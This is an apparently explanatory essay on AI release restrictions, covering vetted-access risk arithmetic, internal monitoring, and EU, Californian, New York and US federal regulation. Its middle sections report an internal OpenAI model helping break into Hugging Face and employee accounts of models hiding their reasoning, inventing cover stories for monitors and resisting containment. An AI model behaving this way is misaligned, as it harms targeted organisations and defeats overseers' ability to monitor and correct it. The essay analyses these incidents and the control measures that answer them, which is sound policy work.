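Suppose a company's public AI service has ten million users, of whom one in 10,000 would like to carry out a serious attack. If the safeguards stop 99% of these 1,000 people, ten get the help they want. The company also gives 10,000 vetted accounts a version without cyber safeguards, and criminals buy or steal one in 1,000 of those accounts, which adds another ten attackers. In this invented case, the small programme for vetted users adds as much risk as the whole public service, and doubling the number of vetted accounts would double the programme's risk.

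Companies can make accounts harder to steal, for example by tying each one to a physical key and the customer's own network. Monitoring vetted customers helps less than monitoring the public, because a professional who tests a bank's defences with permission does much the same things as a criminal who attacks the bank. Telling them apart requires knowing who owns the target and what they agreed to. A vetting programme should therefore probably limit what each customer may attack, as well as who can become a customer.

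In its Astra announcements, OpenAI does not say how many applications it has rejected, or how many accounts it has suspended or found to be held by people who should not have access. The case for vetted access therefore depends mostly on reasoning. That matters because the dollar estimate by Anterola and colleagues assumed that vetting would work.

Restriction also works only for a limited time. Open-weight models have been matching the best closed models some months later, and anyone can then run them without an account. Competitors with closed models can catch up even faster. Within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as an early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated break-in. A single company's restriction may therefore delay public access to such capabilities by a few months at most, and by less if a competitor makes an equally capable model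 public.

A delay of a few months can help a great deal, but only if software companies, hospitals and governments hear about the new model before it is released and use the time. This is a reason to announce a restricted model openly, as all three companies did, even though rivals and criminals also learn from the announcement what is now possible.

### The risk that stays inside the company

Restricting customers' access has no direct effect on what a model does in the company's own research. For example, an internal OpenAI model played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI did not learn of the incident until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), and later deactivated the model.

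Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also reported that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the model was in one respect more dangerous inside the company than it would have been as a product. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and experiment in which models used tools. Customers, however, reached its models only through a service with several layers of protection.

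In response, the company immediately suspended research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

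OpenAI used the pauses to change how it supervises research. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough monitors, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity. An hour is much better than a week, but a capable agent can do a lot in that time. A new model also has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it internally.

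These measures probably did more to reduce the risk of losing control than the limits on Astra's customers did, because they apply where the known incidents began. OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, regardless of whether the company plans to release it. Outsiders can see that OpenAI was willing to pause and change its procedures, which is encouraging. But they have no measurement of how much the pauses reduced the risk, and they have to rely on the company for any further information.

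The question became more urgent on 24 November, when Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release some of their unreleased models, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). Researchers described models that hid their reasoning entirely or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some models had been hard to contain in internal tests.

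If these employees are right, keeping such models internal solves only part of the problem. A model whose written reasoning can't be trusted is hard to monitor, whether the user is a customer or a colleague. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The employees are reporting doubts rather than measurements, and people who speak to reporters may worry more than their colleagues do. But they have access to evidence that outsiders lack, and some would lose money if their employer sold less.

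Restricting a model might even increase the risk from the developer's internal use of it. A company that has spent heavily on a model it can't sell has a strong incentive to get value from it in another way, perhaps by running thousands of copies on AI research. But a restriction also prevents customers from running the model as an agent, which removes the risk of those agents going wrong.

A rough calculation shows how the outcome can depend on timing. Suppose a company keeps a model internal for six months, with these effects on expected harm.

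| Effect over six months | No comparable open model | Comparable open model after two months |
|---|---|---|
| Less misuse | −$600 million | −$200 million |
| Flaws that defenders would have fixed with the model | +$150 million | +$50 million |
| Loss of control, after subtracting the customers' agents | +$250 million | +$250 million |
| Total | −$200 million | +$100 million |

The first two effects shrink to a third in the last column because attackers and defenders can both switch to the open model after two months. The internal risk continues for as long as the company uses its own model. All these figures are invented, and the loss-of-control figure could well be negative in a company with good internal controls. Still, a company that checks only how much misuse a restriction prevents could keep the restriction after it starts doing more harm than good. The company could also reduce the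 harm by limiting its own use of the model, which Astra's pauses show is possible.

### When reducing one risk raises another

Withholding a model concentrates its power among those who still have access. Google's internal teams and its chosen partners can use a version of Argon that other people can't buy, and Anthropic decides which organisations are suitable for Mythos. If such a model can find software flaws that nobody else can find, a few companies decide whose software becomes safer first. They will tend to choose large organisations with good security teams. Criminals may then attack small clinics instead of well-protected banks, so some of the banks' risk shifts to the clinics.

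People can benefit from a model without having access to it. The security company Wiz uses Argon to scan critical public infrastructure and fix dangerous exposures for free, so a water company could benefit without having an account. The News International notes that companies could also offer products for science or office work without giving broad access to the underlying model. This shares the benefits better than secrecy does, but the company that controls the model still chooses which problems it will work on. It also doesn't help a government or rival that fears what that company might do.

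Vetting can also unfairly exclude many honest people, because almost everyone who applies is honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them are criminals. A check that catches 90% of criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants will stop nine criminals and about 500 honest people. Rejecting that many honest people may be justified if each criminal could do enormous damage, but it is harder to justify if the criminals can use an open model instead.

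The 500 are unlikely to be a random sample. A registered company in a rich country can easily produce the documents a vetting team wants, while an independent researcher in a poorer country may have none of them. If the check wrongly rejects 4% of honest applicants in the first group and 16% in the second, those in the second are four times as likely to lose access. The check would still pass the four-fifths guideline, because the ratio of the acceptance rates, 84% and 96%, is 0.875, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Auditors should therefore look at wrongful rejections as well as acceptance rates.

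The same problem can occur without an application form. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, but does not explain in its announcements how it identifies them. If it rates an account as riskier because of the owner's country or language, this safeguard against misuse becomes discriminatory. Allowing users to appeal to a human reviewer would help if they know they have been classified as higher risk.

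Stricter safeguards also interfere with ordinary work. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users were already frustrated by the gradual release and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it. The interference is mostly an inconvenience, but if the safeguards stop a hospital's engineer from closing a security hole, they leave the hospital exposed to the kind of attack they are meant to prevent.

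Releasing a model's weights helps researchers study bias, but it also makes criminal misuse harder to stop. Researchers who have the weights can test the model as often as they like, publish their methods and let others repeat the test on exactly the same model. The developer can't block their accounts or replace the model halfway through the study. Criminals who have the weights can also use the model as often as they like, share their methods and keep using the same model without being blocked.

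Keeping a model's weights closed need not prevent most audits of discrimination. An auditor who wants to compare thousands of paired job applications needs only an account and permission to run the test, and should usually test the public version because most employers will use it. A developer could therefore keep the weights closed but promise not to suspend accounts for auditing and to keep old versions available long enough to repeat a study. These promises would demand little of the developer and would remove one of the better arguments for open weights. They would not help with a model that a company uses only internally, for instance to choose its own staff, because outsiders could not test it.

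A delay to someone's software project doesn't justify giving everyone a model that might help start an epidemic. These conflicts deserve the most attention when restricting access and allowing it could both cause serious harm. The company then needs to estimate both harms, and saying that it restricted access to be safe is not an adequate explanation.

### Data that would show whether restriction works

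Developers could test their vetting by having an outside tester submit false applications and count how many succeed. If none of 60 realistic applications succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 5%, at least for attackers of similar skill. Developers should also publish how many vetted accounts they found were being used by people who should not have had access, and how long each account stayed open. A high count could mean either poor vetting or good detection, so it is more useful alongside how long the accounts stayed open.

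A company that can't admit everyone at once could measure the benefit to defenders by choosing the order of admission by lottery. If 10% of qualified organisations normally suffer a serious breach each year and access halves that rate, a study of about 435 organisations with access and 435 still waiting would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Fairwind is already adding hundreds of partners. The organisations still waiting would be no worse off than in an ordinary queue, and hospitals with an urgent need could go first and be left out of the comparison.

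The effect on attackers is harder to isolate. Investigators could compare attacks before and after a general release, but other things also change. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and OpenAI launched Astra within the same three days in September, so a rise in attacks that month could be due to either model or neither. Reports from victims and the police would be more useful if they recorded which model an attacker used and how they got access. Many attacks through accounts stolen from vetted users would count against restriction, and many attacks with open models would suggest that restriction had mainly diverted attackers.

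Regular tests of new open-weight models would show how long a restriction delays wider access to a dangerous capability. Testers could have each model attempt the same difficult break-in and record when one first matches the restricted model. They could then compare that delay with the time hospitals and other users take to install security fixes. If open models catch up after five months and most hospitals need eight, the restriction will stop being effective before most hospitals are protected, however well the vetting works.

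To assess the risk of loss of control, OpenAI could compare the rates of unauthorised actions in its internal and public use of Astra, since it monitors both in similar ways. It would have to include the number of tasks and the time to detection, and allow for researchers deliberately giving models harder and riskier work. If internal use were several times as dangerous per task, a company that withheld its next model from the public would also have to explain how it would restrict its own staff's use of it.

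## What regulators can block and who should decide

In each of the 2026 release decisions, the company that built the model decided who could use it. Public authorities have so far had few ways to overrule these decisions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model off the EU market. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety rules, but the state's main AI safety law does not let it stop a release. No US federal law appears to give an agency general power to block a model for being unsafe.

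### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, protect them against theft, report serious incidents and reduce systemic risks. These are risks that arise from a model's advanced capabilities and could spread widely, with serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

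The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

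*Article 93*, the official text on the AI Act Service Desk, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request.

Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Suppose an evaluation finds that a publicly available model can break into hospital networks. The provider might offer to limit the model's hacking functions to vetted users, and the Commission could make that restriction legally binding without banning the model.

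The Act doesn't require approval before release, so a model can stay on the market until the Commission has grounds to act. This is the reverse of the proof-first rule. The Commission's blocking power applies to models on the market, so it would do little about a model that a company runs only on its own computers in California. If a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission can order it to stop distributing them but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

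So far the Commission has mostly requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies.

On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic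 about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model by early December.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act gives no figure for how much systemic risk is too much. Each provider sets its own limits under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's duties. Most leading developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

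A signatory first defines measurable "risk tiers" for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. It then compares the model with these tiers, allows a safety margin, and determines whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. It may go ahead only if they are. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

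This step applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so it could stop a training run or an internal deployment, which the Commission would struggle to do with its market powers. It combines the separate-limits rule with part of the proof-first rule, because the provider needs a positive finding before it continues. The provider makes that finding itself, although the Code normally requires tests by independent outside evaluators and the AI Office can challenge the result.

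Every signatory of the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) lists the same four in announcing the framework it wrote to meet these duties. The Code treats discrimination less strictly, listing non-discrimination, as part of fundamental rights, among the examples that providers should consider when they look for further systemic risks. A provider might conclude that bias in hiring comes from how employers use its model, not from the model's advanced capabilities, and then set no limit for it.

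The Act's delayed rules for particular uses, such as hiring, are supposed to cover that case. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact for enforcement.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

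Many serious harms fall outside this definition. An attack by a hacker who closely supervises a model's work may not count, because a human is overseeing the model. Millions of small thefts don't count unless they form a single incident, however large the total loss. A hiring model that unfairly rejects a million people doesn't count either, because it kills nobody and damages no property.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which disasters a company must plan for, but don't limit how likely such a disaster may be. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its own thresholds and safeguards. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework.

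This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises not to release any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe breaks the law if it releases one at 2 in 1,000. A competitor that promised only "appropriate safeguards" might release a model at 20 in 1,000 without clearly breaking the law. A company can also leave out conditions for halting deployment or development, and then it can't be in breach of them. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of twelve company policies, of which nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

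SB 53 still improves on a voluntary promise. A large developer has to publish and justify any important change to its framework within 30 days, and it may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But a $1 million penalty is only 0.005% of $20 billion in annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably matter more to a company of that size.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

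### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a developer skipped a $5 million safeguard that would have removed a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, it saved $5 million but left others with an expected loss of $10 million. The original bar was therefore closest to the net-benefit rule, except that a court would review the developer's calculation.

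The ban on unsafe releases does not appear to have survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to SB 53. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws now define catastrophic risk in the same way, with a threshold of 50 people instead of 100. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both as transparency legislation, which is also consistent with the ban having been removed. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish and follow their own rules, so it relies on separate limits that each company chooses.

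### The federal position

The Trump administration has mainly tried to prevent states from regulating AI. The president signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override those laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress had not enacted the draft by July.

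On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't establish when a company must withhold a model, so it contains none of the four rules. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

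Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $7.5 million. The senators will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when the new Congress begins. Their party will then control both houses, but President Trump can veto the bill if it passes.

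In September, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including tests that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei has proposed a more detailed system of outside control than any other head of a leading AI company. In June 2026 he compared AI models to aircraft, which need technical testing before they can carry passengers. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The list does not include discrimination. The government could block or reverse a release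 if it found the risk unacceptable, so a public authority would be applying the separate-limits rule.

Amodei's plan of 30 November covers more stages of a model's life. Its main additions, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, include a requirement that companies assess a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would also work inside each company. To slow the whole field, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, because thresholds would let a company move faster by making its models safer. Parekh calls the plan close to "a license to train".

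The fifth element is a mandatory wait before a new model may be used to help build a more capable one. According to the first part of Parekh's commentary (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company's six-week delay applies to pretraining its next model.

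A wait of 60 to 90 days would give evaluators far more time than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra, though not enough for a laboratory trial with hundreds of novices. But the wait doesn't match any of the four rules. It would delay a safe model as long as a dangerous one, and if it simply ran out, a company could use a model nobody had shown to be safe. The wait makes more sense combined with the power to block a model that fails its tests.

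### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each shared threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

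This applies the proof-first rule in stages and to every developer at once. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal lacks a level for the first threshold, someone to check that companies comply, and a consequence if they don't. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless a government authorised it.

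OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words in a text the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> just before each one appears, its perplexity is

(1/p<sub>1</sub> × 1/p<sub>2</sub> × … × 1/p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one-half, the perplexity falls to 2.

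An outside tester could check a model's perplexity quickly if everyone used the same text and the models had not seen it in training. But perplexity measures general skill at prediction, not danger. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had since learned, through reinforcement learning, to break into networks, or could run for days with access to a bank's computers. Perplexity is therefore better for deciding which models need closer testing than which ones to release. Koessler and colleagues reached the same conclusion about computing power.

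### Approval on the model of medicines

A stricter system would treat AI models like new medicines. In the United States, a drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. This follows the proof-first rule by placing the burden of proof on the company, but the FDA also weighs benefits. It may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects that it would not accept in a headache treatment.

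If regulators approved AI models for stated uses, as they do drugs, they could approve a model for repairing software but not for ranking job applicants until its developer provided evidence about bias. The risk of discrimination would then affect the decision, which it doesn't under SB 53 or Amodei's plan. But doctors can already prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, and users find new purposes for general-purpose models every day. The developer would have to block the unapproved uses, and some users would get around the blocks.

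Speed is a bigger problem. According to Amodei, a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 69 days after Fable 5.1, so an agency that took 90 days to review each version would still have been reviewing 5.1 when 5.2 was ready. The agency could approve a family of similar models together, but it would need a reliable way to tell when a new version was different enough to require a fresh review.

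In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) take a more modest lesson from medicine and food safety, that manufacturers shouldn't be the only judges of their own products. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check whether models have crossed them. Their eight categories of risk include discrimination, so they favour a broader version of the separate-limits rule than either company does.

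| Law or proposal | Who sets the limit | What an authority could stop | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, case by case | Availability in the EU | Separate limits, with the burden of proof on the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Each provider, subject to challenge | Nothing beyond the Act's own powers | Separate limits, with a proof-first step |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Each developer | Nothing, though the state can seek penalties | Separate limits |
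| RAISE Act as first passed | The courts | An unreasonably risky release | Net-benefit |
| Amodei's November plan | A public agency | Releases and training runs | Separate limits, plus a fixed wait |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Developers together | Not specified | Proof-first |
| Approval as for medicines | A regulator | Any sale without approval | Proof-first, then net-benefit |

None of these uses the summed-harm rule, understandably, since a regulator would need estimates of expected harm that don't yet exist for most of the risks. Anterola and colleagues hope that common minimum thresholds, with an agreed way to measure them, would at least stop companies from competing to have the weakest thresholds.

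### Who knows enough to decide

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, because they can see the training data, run tests before anyone else has access and watch how millions of people use the product. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. A regulator that learns of an incident this way cannot prevent the next one.

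Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. A technology's effects are also hard to foresee until it is too widespread to control easily. He used to see this as a reason to require only transparency, but has argued since June that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

Better access would reduce the information gap. Parekh, who worked at Goldman Sachs for two decades, compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to the examiners whom American bank supervisors send into large banks. Those examiners get access, but that doesn't always prevent failures. Supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but didn't make the bank fix them in time. An evaluator inside an AI company would similarly need someone outside it who was able and willing to act on a warning.

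Developers' knowledge also has limits, as OpenAI's week-long delay in discovering the break-in showed.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A developer receives the income from a release, while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Suppose a release would earn a company $500 million but has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the company is worth $30 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $300 million. Its shareholders can therefore expect to profit from a release that would, on average, leave everyone else worse off.

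The threat of lawsuits narrows this gap but can't close it, because a bankrupt company can't pay its victims. Amodei wants regulation and liability to work together and doesn't think complying with the rules should protect a company from being sued. Newman and colleagues argue more broadly that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", because the whole public faces these risks.

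Knowing how a model works doesn't make someone an authority on how much risk the public should accept. As in the invented case, two directors can agree on every estimate and still disagree about release. An elected government has a better claim than either director to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its claim is weaker for people who can't vote in its elections. An AI system that escaped from a Californian laboratory could harm people in Kenya, who have no say in California's laws or Europe's.

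Regulators have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame an agency that approves a disastrous model, but few people will notice the patients who died because it delayed a useful one. A government might also block a model because the company's chief executive had criticised the president. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four named risks and require a defined procedure and protection against political favouritism. Courts would probably have to enforce these limits, and they can take months to decide a case.

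### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, see Anthropic's calls for regulation as regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules that are supposed to control it, often to keep out competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

The worry that regulation would favor large companies is reasonable, because they can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't. If testing a model cost $20 million, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $200 million. The leading companies also employ many of the people who understand the tests, so an agency would depend on them for advice and staff.

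Some features of Amodei's plan make it an odd way to protect a leading company, though. The testing would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most small developers, and the government could stop Anthropic's own training runs. The compulsory wait would hurt the leader most, because rivals could catch up during it. Amodei also intends his principles to guide state and foreign laws, whereas a company that wanted one convenient regulator would be more likely to ask Congress to override the states.

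Capability thresholds could still favour companies that cross them before the law takes effect. If Anthropic and OpenAI already had highly capable models and a newcomer had to pass a review before training one, the law would protect the two companies' lead. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the same review for existing models. They could also charge testing fees in proportion to revenue and bar evaluators from taking jobs at companies they recently inspected.

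Industry would still influence the rules if the government stayed out. Under SB 53 and the White House accord, companies already write their own limits, which gives them about as much control over the rules as a captured regulator could.

### Dividing the decision

The developer, outside evaluators and a public authority could each handle the part of the decision that suits them best. The developer has to be able to stop a model at once, because no public agency could respond to an escaping AI agent within an hour, the limit OpenAI now sets for itself. Evaluators whom the developer can't dismiss should check what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. A public authority should set the limit on risk and have the final say over releases that could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't need to approve every chatbot update.

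The law would also have to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and could keep a useful model from hospitals for months if it counts as refusal. The rule could depend on how easily the developer can reverse the release. For example, the law could reasonably let a company give 500 vetted users access to a model when the deadline passes, because the company can close their accounts the next day, but not let it publish the weights.
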